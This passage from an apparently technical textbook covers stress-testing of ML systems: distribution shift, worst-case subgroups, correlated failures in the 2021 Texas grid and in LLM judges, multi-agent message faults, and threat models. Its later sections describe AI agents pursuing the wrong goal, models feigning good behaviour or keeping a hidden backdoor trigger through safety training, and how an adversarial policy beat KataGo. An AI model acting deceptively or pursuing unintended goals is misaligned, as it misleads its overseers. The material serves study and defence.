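A tester can also alter the inputs by a known amount, increase that amount in steps and plot the resulting cost. Several kinds of alteration are worth trying because their effects differ widely. D'Amour and colleagues tested image classifiers on pixelated images and also on images with altered brightness or contrast. At the heaviest setting, the classifiers scored 60.7% with altered brightness but only 9.1% with altered contrast.

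When testers alter an input, they have to know the correct output for the altered version. Adding a two-degree error to the temperature feed doesn't change true demand, so the recorded demand is still correct. If the weather itself is two degrees warmer, demand changes too, and the old record is no longer a valid test case. For language-model agents, rewording an instruction without changing its meaning is like adding an error to the feed, because the correct response stays the same.

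*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) provides a guarantee for cases in which the inputs change but their correct labels stay the same. It measures the shift by Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The guarantee applies to a version of the model that adds random noise to its inputs, and it bounds how much average performance can change when the shift is within a given distance.

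### The worst distribution within a set distance

Held-out data and perturbations test shifts that somebody thought of. The alternative is to search for the most damaging shift of a given size:

sup { E_Q[ℓ] : D(Q, P) ≤ ρ }

E_Q[ℓ] is the average loss when the data come from distribution Q, D is a measure of distance between distributions, ρ is the largest distance allowed, and sup (supremum) means the highest value the average can reach or approach. Distributionally robust optimisation uses the same expression to choose a plan, but here the system is already fixed and the tester only measures how badly it could perform. For a scheduler, ℓ should measure the loss resulting from its decisions, not the forecast error.

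A version that is easier to interpret covers every group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, show that the average loss in the worst such group equals the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. This average is known in finance as conditional value-at-risk.

Suppose 90% of a scheduler's cases cost 1 and 10% cost 11. The mean cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. The worst 20% of cases average 6, because half of them cost 11 and half cost 1. The worst 10% average 11. In this example, the average cost of the worst fraction α of cases is 1 + 1/α for any α from 0.1 to 1.

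Selecting the most expensive cases individually may be too pessimistic, because no real change in conditions would select exactly those. Li and colleagues therefore let the tester define groups by chosen attributes, such as temperature and time of day. If the only attribute is whether the day is hot, and hot days make up 10% of cases and contain half of the expensive ones, the worst 10% averages 6 instead of 11.

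Testers also have to examine attributes in combination. Li and colleagues studied a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin and found that its error varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone. Their method does not need a list of groups in advance. It uses part of the data to train a second model that predicts loss from the attributes, then averages the loss over the fraction of the remaining data where predicted loss is highest, correcting for the second model's errors.

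### The smallest shift that breaches a limit

A tester can work backwards by setting a limit on cost and looking for the smallest shift that would breach it. Banks do something similar in a *reverse stress test*, which starts from the bank's failure and identifies events that could cause it.

For groups, the answer is the smallest fraction α of cases at which the worst-case average is still acceptable. If the limit in the example is 3, then 1 + 1/α = 3 gives α = 50%. Any group containing at least half of the cases has an average within the limit, but a smaller group might not. If the limit is 6, the same holds for any group containing at least 20% of the cases.

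Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, measure the shift by KL divergence instead. For a cost *R* and a limit *y*, they define a system's stability as

*I* = inf { KL(Q‖P) : E_Q[*R*] ≥ *y* },

the smallest divergence that raises the average cost to *y*. The shift that achieves this multiplies the probability of each case by a factor that grows exponentially with its cost, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

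This measure can distinguish between systems that score the same on an ordinary test. Suppose a second scheduler has a cost of 1 in half of cases and 3 in the other half. Its average cost is 2, the same as that of the scheduler in the example. The first scheduler's average rises to 3 if the share of high-cost cases increases from 10% to 20%, a divergence of only 0.04. The second scheduler's average reaches 3 only if every case is high-cost, a divergence of 0.69. An operator who is worried about shift should prefer the second scheduler.

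Limits far above the average cost are harder to test because the estimate depends on rare, high-cost cases. If costs follow an exponential distribution, Namkoong and colleagues' formula implies that halving the estimate's error takes roughly four times as much data when the limit is twice the average cost, and roughly 16 times as much when it is four times the average.

### Is the choice of distance arbitrary?

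The usual objection to worst-case tests is that the result depends on the distance measure and the size of shift the tester chooses. Li and colleagues share some of this concern. They write that researchers have often modelled shifts for mathematical convenience, which makes the results hard to interpret and often too pessimistic.

The choice of distance also affects which dangers a stress test misses. A limit on KL divergence allows recorded cases to become more or less common but does not allow new values. If a faulty sensor shifts every temperature by 0.1 degrees, to values not in the record, the KL divergence is infinite, so a test with any finite limit excludes the fault. A test based on Wasserstein distance can easily include it, but Bennouna and Van Parys (2022) point out in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* that this distance guards inefficiently against the ordinary errors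 of a small sample.

Making the set large enough that it almost certainly contains the true distribution does not solve the problem either. With Wasserstein distance, the required size shrinks very slowly as data accumulate. Liu and colleagues give a formula in which halving the size takes 2^*d* times as much data, where *d* is the number of variables, or about 1,000 times as much for ten variables.

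An operator can set α to match the smallest group it wants to protect. For the warfarin data, Li and colleagues suggest 5%, the share of the least represented racial group among patients aged 50 or over. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) recommends reporting results for a range of α. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) rules out many absurd worst cases by letting only a chosen part of the distribution change. For example, a tester could keep temperatures as recorded and vary only how cloudy it is at each temperature.

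Engineers can instead ask how far the data must shift before performance becomes unacceptable. This avoids having to choose the size of the shift in advance, and engineers usually have a better idea of what performance they can tolerate than of what shift is plausible. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) calls such measures more intuitive for this reason. The measures still require a way to calculate the distance between distributions. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, offer one that covers both corrupted values and changes in how common each group is.

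These replies address the size better than the distance. A divergence of 0.04 means little by itself, so the tester should look at which cases the worst distribution makes more common and judge whether such a shift could happen. Namkoong and colleagues compare this judgement to the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Critics could propose a hidden factor to explain the link, but it would have had to be implausibly strong.

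### Equal scores, different models

Worst-case tests can reveal differences between two schedulers with the same average cost. Even models that differ only in their random seed can perform differently under stress, as D'Amour and colleagues found when they tested image classifiers on pixelated images. They call the cause *underspecification*: many different models would do equally well on held-out data, and the training procedure provides no basis for choosing among them.

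An epidemic forecast shows how this happens. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at β − 1/*D* per day, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person is infectious. Forecasters can estimate the difference between the two terms from early records, but not β or *D* separately. If infections grow at 0.1 per day, both β = 0.2 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.6 with *D* = 2 fit the records. The first pair predicts that 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 1.5%. In D'Amour and colleagues' own simulation, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

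The researchers found similar gaps in practical systems:

- Ten models that detect eye disease, differing only in the random starting point of their final training, varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.
- They built 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure from British data. How well a predictor did on other British people said little about how well it did on people from other backgrounds (a rank correlation of 0.135).
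- Language models that scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on a test of sentence similarity differed greatly in their reliance on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation with actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

More training data helped but did not solve the problem. Image models pretrained on a much larger collection averaged 55.5% on pixelated images, almost three times the score of the standard models. Yet their scores on the contrast test had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, about 20 times that on ordinary images. The evidence is weaker for skin-disease models tested across skin types, where most of the variation could have come from small samples.

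Retraining several copies of a model also helps to explain a failure. If all the copies fail in the same way, the training data probably contained a misleading clue, such as the surgical ink around suspicious moles that one skin-cancer model relied on. If only some copies fail, the training data fit both the failing and the successful copies, and the developer can use the stress test to choose among them.

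Namkoong and colleagues later found the same pattern over time. They trained two standard types of model on 2015 data to predict who was using health care. The models were almost equally accurate on other data from 2015, but their accuracy differed greatly in later years. For operators, this means that a passed stress test applies only to the trained copy of the scheduler that was tested. They have to run the test again after retraining, even with the same code and data.

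### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can also fail by keeping its skills but using them for a goal that its developers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the far right.

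In training, reaching the coin and running to the right earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour learning one goal over the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if a training environment cannot distinguish two goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. The reward in the coin example was correct, so the failure did not come from optimising a flawed proxy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the two problems separately, as "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation".

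If generator A was the cheapest in every training case, a scheduler might learn to run A as much as possible instead of minimising cost. If A's fuel price then doubled, the scheduler would still produce workable schedules, but they would rely on an expensive generator.

It is hard to predict which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained one to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. However, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes.

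Brown and Young tested 108 agents in 276 mazes, each containing a different pair of objects. The agents' choices were consistent enough that, for 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, a single score for each object predicted which one an agent would reach more often. Goals from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal. The study used one type of network and trained each agent once, so the details may not generalise. Still, an operator who retrains a scheduler for a new purpose should check whether it still favours the old purpose.

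More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found that some tasks need more. In two of their three maze games, standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one, while in the third, 1% was enough. They attribute this to training stopping at a policy that is nearly optimal on average. If the levels that separate the goals are rare enough, a policy can get all of them wrong and still be nearly optimal.

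They then used a worst-case search during training, repeatedly selecting levels with high *regret*, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward. Searching for the lowest reward would not work as well, because it can select levels that no agent could solve. When the researchers calculated regret exactly, their most flexible method taught the agent the right goal in all three games, even when only 1 level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. When they estimated regret from the agent's own results, the same method did worse than standard training in the most complex game. The agent had rarely done well on the levels that distinguished the goals, so its estimated regret there was small.

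Language models can show a similar pattern, at least when researchers build it in. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small model two behaviours. In one, it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and in the other it did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, even though the questions were identical apart from the label. In a version with years as labels, a model trained on 2025 tasks performed poorly on 2026 and 2027 tasks, and further training on 2026 tasks did not help with 2027. Because the researchers planted these behaviours, the experiment shows that such failures are possible, not how common they are. Tests of a regularly retrained system should therefore include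 a period not covered by the latest training.

A tester can distinguish a wrong goal from lost competence by creating cases in which the intended goal and the suspected wrong one conflict, then scoring the system on both. For the scheduler, that means making generator A expensive and recording total cost and how much A runs. If the scheduler produces workable schedules but runs A constantly at high cost, it has probably learned the wrong goal. If its schedules no longer work, it has lost the ability to schedule under the new prices.

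## When several components shift together

Making generator A expensive changes only one condition, but in a cold spell households turn up their heating, wind turbines ice over and generators freeze, all on the same night.

Suppose all three generators on the small grid are running and a wind farm adds 200 MW, giving 1,500 MW of supply for 950 MW of demand. The cold could raise demand by 250 MW, stop the wind farm or disable generator B, which supplies 400 MW. With 550 MW to spare, the grid can still meet demand after any one of these changes. All three together reduce the margin by 850 MW, leaving 300 MW of demand unmet. Testing each change separately would have shown no shortage, because each one alone only uses up spare capacity.

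### Texas, February 2021

In November 2020, ERCOT (2020), which runs most of the Texas grid, published its assessment of the coming winter. It expected 82,513 MW of supply and a peak demand of 57,699 MW, and calculated how much capacity would be left in four cases:

- Normal demand and typical outages: 16,198 MW
- Normal demand, typical outages and low wind: 10,919 MW
- Extreme demand and typical outages: 5,892 MW
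- Extreme demand and extreme outages: 1,352 MW

No case combined extreme demand, extreme outages and low wind. ERCOT put the loss from low wind at 5,279 MW. Subtracting that from the last case gives a shortage of 3,927 MW, so the assessment already contained the numbers needed to show that a blackout was possible.

The storm came in February, and FERC investigated it jointly with NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* puts peak demand at a record 69,871 MW on the evening of 14 February. From the next morning, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable for more than two days. To stop the grid from collapsing, operators cut off as much as 20,000 MW of demand. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died.

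Combining the three extremes would have shown a risk of a blackout but badly understated its size. ERCOT's figures for extreme outages and low wind add up to about 19,200 MW, little more than half of what was actually unavailable. ERCOT's assessment for the following winter did combine high outages with low renewable output, and S&P Global (2021) reported that the most extreme cases could lead to power cuts.

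### Common causes

The earlier table for the small grid treated high demand and breakdowns as independent. In the storm, the cold raised demand and caused many of the breakdowns, so breakdowns were linked both to demand and to each other. Across the affected region, freezing accounted for 44% of generator outages, reductions in output and failed starts. Fuel problems accounted for another 31%, mostly because gas production fell as wells froze or lost power. The cold could therefore stop a gas generator that was itself in perfect order.

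Some failures also caused others. Power cuts shut down gas facilities that supplied power stations. As generators dropped out, the grid's frequency fell so low that operators had nine minutes to prevent a further 17,000 MW from disconnecting automatically.

Reliability engineers allow for shared causes with a number called the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its backup. Take two backups that each fail 1% of the time:

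- If their failures are independent, both fail 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time.
- If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, that cause disables both 0.1% of the time. Each also fails by itself 0.9% of the time. Both therefore fail about 0.1% + 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.11% of the time.

The shared cause makes a joint failure 11 times as likely and further backups nearly useless. A third backup would cut the joint failure rate by a factor of 100 if failures were independent, but only from 0.108% to 0.100% if the same cause disables all three. With two backups, reducing the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth lowers the rate to 0.02%.

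The storm gave a real example of a backup that the cause of the failures did not reach. In the neighbouring grids, unavailable generation averaged 14,500 MW in MISO's southern region and 20,000 MW in SPP, together about as much as in Texas. But MISO and SPP could import power from further east, where the cold was less severe, and these transfers peaked at nearly 13,000 MW. ERCOT could import only slightly more than 1,000 MW. At their worst points, MISO and SPP cut off 3,418 MW of demand, about a sixth of the Texas figure.

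The shared fraction is hard to estimate because joint failures are rare. A tester can at least list everything two components both depend on, such as a weather feed, a fuel supply or a software library, and remove each in turn.

### Choosing combinations to test

Ten factors with three values each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cases, usually too many to run. Combinatorial testing instead covers every combination of values for any small group of factors. In the pairwise version, every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of each other factor. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, for a total of 405. A single test covers 45 of these, and a well-chosen set of fewer than 20 tests can cover them all.

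ERCOT's figures show what pairwise coverage can miss. With two values each for demand, outages and wind, four tests are enough to cover every pair:

| Demand | Outages | Wind | Capacity left |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | typical | normal | 16,198 MW |
| extreme | extreme | normal | 1,352 MW |
| extreme | typical | low | 613 MW |
| normal | extreme | low | 5,582 MW |

The grid has spare capacity in every test but runs short when all three factors are at their worst. A different set of four tests would have included that case, so finding the failure is partly luck. With ten three-valued factors, there are 3,240 ways to set three of the factors, and 19 tests can cover at most 2,280 of them. Covering them all takes at least 27 tests, and even those could miss failures that need four or five conditions.

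Recording the margin as well as pass or fail makes a small set of tests more informative. In the third test, the margin is only 613 MW, so almost any further loss would cause power cuts. The results also depend on how the specification defines failure. S&P Global reports that ERCOT must hold at least 2,300 MW in reserve and can declare an emergency below that level. Two of the four tests fail by that standard.

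Pairwise testing also gives no extra weight to combinations that a common cause makes likely. Testers should therefore add cases in which one event, such as a cold spell, pushes everything it affects to a bad value. *2021 Summer Resource Adequacy in the ERCOT Region* used such combined cases. It found that Texas could probably get through the summer in normal weather, but that higher demand, more breakdowns and low wind together were likely to create emergency conditions.

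Grid planners follow a standard procedure for equipment failures. They first check that the grid can withstand losing any one element, such as a generator or a power line (N−1). They then test the loss of two, either at once (N−2) or with time for operators to adjust in between (N−1−1). The small grid fails the N−1 check because losing generator A leaves 900 MW of supply for 950 MW of demand.

The same procedure works for software. A scheduling system with 20 components, such as models and data feeds, needs 20 tests with one component missing and 190 with two missing. Letting the scheduler replan between the two losses also tests whether it can recover. But a grid with 1,000 elements has 499,500 pairs, and testing them all would still not cover an event like the storm, which affected 1,045 generating units across Texas and its neighbours.

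### Improvements that make the whole worse

Interactions can also hide errors. Suppose the scheduler's demand forecast and wind forecast are both 100 MW too low. The generators have to supply the difference between demand and wind, so the two errors cancel out. If a developer corrects only the wind forecast, the scheduler will plan 100 MW too little generation.

Retraining everything that uses the improved forecast seems the obvious remedy, but it doesn't always work. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call an improvement *self-defeating* if it makes a later model in the system worse even after that model has been retrained. They divide the later model's error into three parts, any of which can grow:

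- *Upstream error* grows when the improvement sacrifices information that the later model needs.
- *Approximation error* grows when the new output is more accurate but the later model is too simple to use it.
- *Estimation error* grows when the later model would need more training data to learn how to use the new output.

Wu and colleagues showed the effect in a system like one a self-driving car might use. One model estimates distances from a pair of camera images, and two others use the estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers changed how they trained the first model, which reduced its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. After retraining, the car detector's average precision, a score out of 100, fell from 39.9 to 38.8. The new distance model was better at close range but worse further away, where most of the cars were.

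The score of one of the two pedestrian detectors fell much further, from 34.4 to 27.6, even though its test covered only people within 20 metres, where the distance estimates had improved. Its training had included people further away, whose outlines had become noisier. When the researchers trained it only on people nearby, the new distance model improved its score. The result comes from one system and one dataset, and the drop for cars is small, but it shows that a better test score for a component does not guarantee a better system.

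Changes that are safe individually can do harm when combined. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system for detecting fake medical images that repeatedly revises itself. In one run it accepted seven changes at once, each safe on its own. Afterwards it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, whereas before it had been better at recognising fakes. Ten more rounds of revision did not restore the earlier balance. Developers should therefore rerun whole-system tests on the exact set of changes they intend to release.

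### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one language model to check another, which helps only if the two make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they do so individually at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the joint rate is

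*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

With error rates of 1% and a correlation of 0.1, the joint error rate is 0.11%, the same as for the two backups. With error rates of 30%, the same correlation raises the joint rate only from 9% to 11%. Shared errors therefore matter most, in relative terms, when each component is reliable.

Measured correlations are much higher than 0.1. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between judges was 0.39. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent votes, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ), gives 2.2 for *k* = 9 judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The majority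 vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the errors may be defensible readings, but the equivalent number for human annotators was 5.8.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) converts Kohli's result into a beta factor. If each judge were wrong 10% of the time, about 46% of its errors would have a common cause, compared with the 10% of failures assumed for the backups.

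Better models may not prevent components from failing together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

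Correlations between pairs can also understate how often every model fails at once. Suppose three models each fail on half of all questions, and any two fail together on a quarter, as they would if they were independent. All three might fail together on a quarter of questions or on none, and the pairwise figures would be the same. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 5.2%, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, but even the low end of its range, 3.0%, is above the prediction.

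A scheduler might use a second forecast as a backup. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At that correlation, averaging two forecasts that each have a standard error of 50 MW reduces the error only to 47 MW, compared with 35 MW if the errors were independent. Errors in demand forecasts may be less correlated, so an operator should measure the correlation, ideally during cold spells and heatwaves, when a backup matters most.

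Combining models brings some benefit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among three AI-written versions of a program reduced average failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites another in which mixing models improved reliability by less than half as much as independence would predict. Choosing models from different families does not guarantee a benefit. Gorbett and colleagues found that it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgements, that rate rose slightly. At such high error rates, much of the overlap would occur by chance, so a more accurate checker may help more than a more unusual one.

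Testers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two models the same pair of claims, exactly one of which must be true, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a lower bound on shared errors.

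### Could alignment techniques fail together?

Developers also combine several techniques for making AI systems behave as intended, hoping that one will work where another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that this depends heavily on the techniques failing independently. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. If a tenth of each technique's failures came from a cause that defeats all ten, they would all fail together about 1% of the time.

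Dung and Mai assessed seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the cheapest techniques are training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. By their assessment, five of the conditions threaten all three. In one, a model learns early in training to feign good behaviour, and in another, judging an answer is no easier than producing it. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable if good behaviour in training fails to carry over to new situations.

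These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, which they call exploratory. Their table and text are inconsistent about whether one technique, iterated amplification, is vulnerable to deception. Identifying a shared weakness also does not establish how often the condition that exposes it arises. Developers can still use the argument to decide what to measure. They should expose the full set of techniques to the same difficult condition and record how often all of them fail. Dung and Mai cite one such experiment, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in which several standard techniques used together failed to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

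### When messages between agents go wrong

In a system of several language-model agents, one bad message can affect every agent that relies on it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied this in more than 29,000 runs covering 100 tasks, among them online shopping and fixing software. They deliberately lost, delayed, shortened or corrupted messages in three layouts:

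- *Sequential*: a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to an agent that makes the final decision.
- *Hierarchical*: a supervisor instructs the worker, checks the evidence and decides.
- *Flat*: the same route as the sequential layout, plus a direct path that carries the worker's evidence to the deciding agent.

With faults, the flat layout completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for the sequential layout and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. The difference comes from the flat layout's direct path from the worker to the deciding agent. When the worker's evidence was lost on its way to the verifier, a copy still reached the deciding agent, and the success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than in the other layouts. When the fault occurred earlier, for example when the request to the worker was lost, the advantage was less than one point because the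 worker had produced no evidence to send.

The overall figure of 53.0% therefore depends on where the researchers placed the faults. In the main experiment, five of the six fault types affected the handover of evidence, which is where the extra path helps. A system that more often loses requests would gain much less from a flat layout. Still, in matched runs, switching to the flat layout rescued 19 to 27% of failures, while switching language models rescued at most 4.5%.

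A second chance to collect information can also make up for the lack of a second path. On some administrative tasks, the agents consulted a web page repeatedly. Of 110 runs that lost one of these observations, 82 later received another, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning they gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing, because the rest still looked valid, but zero when the evidence never arrived. The flat layout did little to prevent silent failures. They occurred in 16.6% of its runs, compared with 17.6% for the sequential layout, and made up about half of the failures that remained. An operator who adds a second path should therefore also check that each message contains everything the next agent needs.

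Zhou and colleagues tested such checks together with resending lost messages and collecting fresh evidence. When corruption affected only the first handover, these measures raised the sequential layout's successes from 0 to 18 out of 18 runs. When it also affected the replacement evidence, they prevented none of the sequential layout's failures, while the flat layout still succeeded every time through its direct path. When corruption also affected that path, the flat layout failed in all 18 runs, with or without the measures.

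## When an adversary responds to the system

Before each run, Zhou and colleagues chose which messages to corrupt. An adversary would find out which messages the agents relied on and corrupt those.

Researchers can measure how much damage an adversary's adaptation adds by comparing the adversary with random disturbances of the same size. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) does this in simplified forms of poker, where an adversary learns which of a program's possible moves to take away. The researchers also removed moves at random in the same number of situations, so any extra damage had to come from the adversary's choice of situations. In one run, the program at first scored +1.0 by exploiting the adversary's early experiments, but its score fell to −0.51 by the 15,000th game, so a short test would have recorded a success. Training the programs for three times as long under attack did not restore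 their performance.

### The opponent's problem

Let π be the system's policy, φ the opponent's strategy and *u*(φ, π) the opponent's payoff. When the system's policy is fixed, the opponent has an ordinary optimisation problem:

max_φ E[*u*(φ, π)]

The solution to the adversary's optimisation problem is called a *best response*. Finding it is similar to searching for a worst-case distribution, except that the search is limited by the adversary's available moves rather than by a distance from the data.

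Suppose a plant owner can overstate the costs of one of two generators, A or B, each day. The owner gains $12,000 by overstating A's costs and $6,000 by overstating B's, but gains nothing if the operator audits that generator that day. The operator can audit only one generator a day. The table shows the owner's average daily gain.

| Operator's policy | Owner picks a generator at random | Owner's best response |
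|---|---|---|
| Always audit A | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Audit A with probability 2/3, otherwise B | $4,000 | $4,000 |

A test in which the owner behaves randomly would favour the first policy. But an owner who learns that policy would overstate B's costs every day and gain 50% more than under the second policy.

No policy can hold a best-responding owner below $4,000, which is the game's *minimax value*. A policy's *exploitability* is the owner's best-response payoff minus this value, so it is $2,000 for the first policy and zero for the second. This definition suits zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In other games, a tester can measure how much an opponent gains by optimising its strategy against the fixed system.

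The order of moves matters because the side that moves second can respond to the other's choice. If the operator could see which costs the owner had overstated, it would audit that generator and the owner would gain nothing. If the operator had to publish a fixed audit timetable, the owner would gain at least $6,000 a day. In general,

max_φ min_π *u*(φ, π) ≤ min_π max_φ *u*(φ, π).

The result can depend on whether the system responds to the opponent or the opponent responds to the system. In a finite zero-sum game where both players can randomise, either order gives the same expected result if both play optimally, because a player can reveal the odds of each choice without revealing which one it will make.

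When a system is deployed with a fixed policy, an adversary can choose its attacks in response. Testing the system on a fixed list of attacks reverses this order, because developers can adjust the system after seeing the list. To find out how the system will fare against an adversary, testers should freeze it before the adversary optimises its attacks.

### What a threat model states

Almost any system will fail against an opponent with unlimited powers, so a test result means little without a *threat model*, a statement of what the adversary wants and can do. It should cover four things:

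- *Goal*: what the opponent is trying to achieve. A plant owner wants higher payments and gains nothing from a blackout as such.
- *Knowledge*: what the opponent can find out, such as the scheduler's code, its past schedules or only today's price.
- *Access*: what the opponent can change or try out. An owner can change its own offers but not the weather feed, and may or may not be able to practise on a copy of the scheduler.
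- *Budget*: how many attempts, how much computing and how much money the opponent can spend, and whether the system stays the same in the meantime.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an attack that assumes unrealistic access to the system. Another team had made the Go program KataGo play badly by adding two stones to the board, one of which KataGo would have had to play itself. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who could force KataGo's moves could simply make it resign.

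### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture the opponent's stones by enclosing them. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. It learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by searching ahead. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. The researchers estimated that at 4,096 visits it was already much stronger than the best human players.

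The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player, and KataGo did not change during the attack. The researchers could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access to it.

The researchers trained the adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Once it won often enough, they switched its opponent to a later version of KataGo or gave KataGo more search.

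The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

Repeating the attack on the repaired version of KataGo produced a different adversary, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This adversary was trained with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 search visits per move. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on expensive home hardware.

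The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo. It beats KataGo because KataGo's network misjudges rings of stones. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture, so an operator relying on that estimate would have had no useful warning.

People could learn the method too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program without help from a computer. The researcher won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

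### Three defences

KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022. Soon afterwards, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used just 32 visits per move. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others. The win rates below are for adversaries trained against each defence, with KataGo or its replacement using 65,536 search visits per move.

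- *Training on prepared positions*: KataGo's developers kept adding examples of known attacks. A new adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version.
- *Repeated attack and defence*: over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. The last adversary won 42% of games against the last KataGo, after training with 26% as much computing.
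- *A different network*: the researchers suspected that KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, was missing large rings. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A new adversary won 78% of games.

All three of these adversaries still used rings, in slightly different shapes. People can easily learn to defend against these variations, but what KataGo learned about one kind of ring did not carry over reliably to others. Another adversary instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

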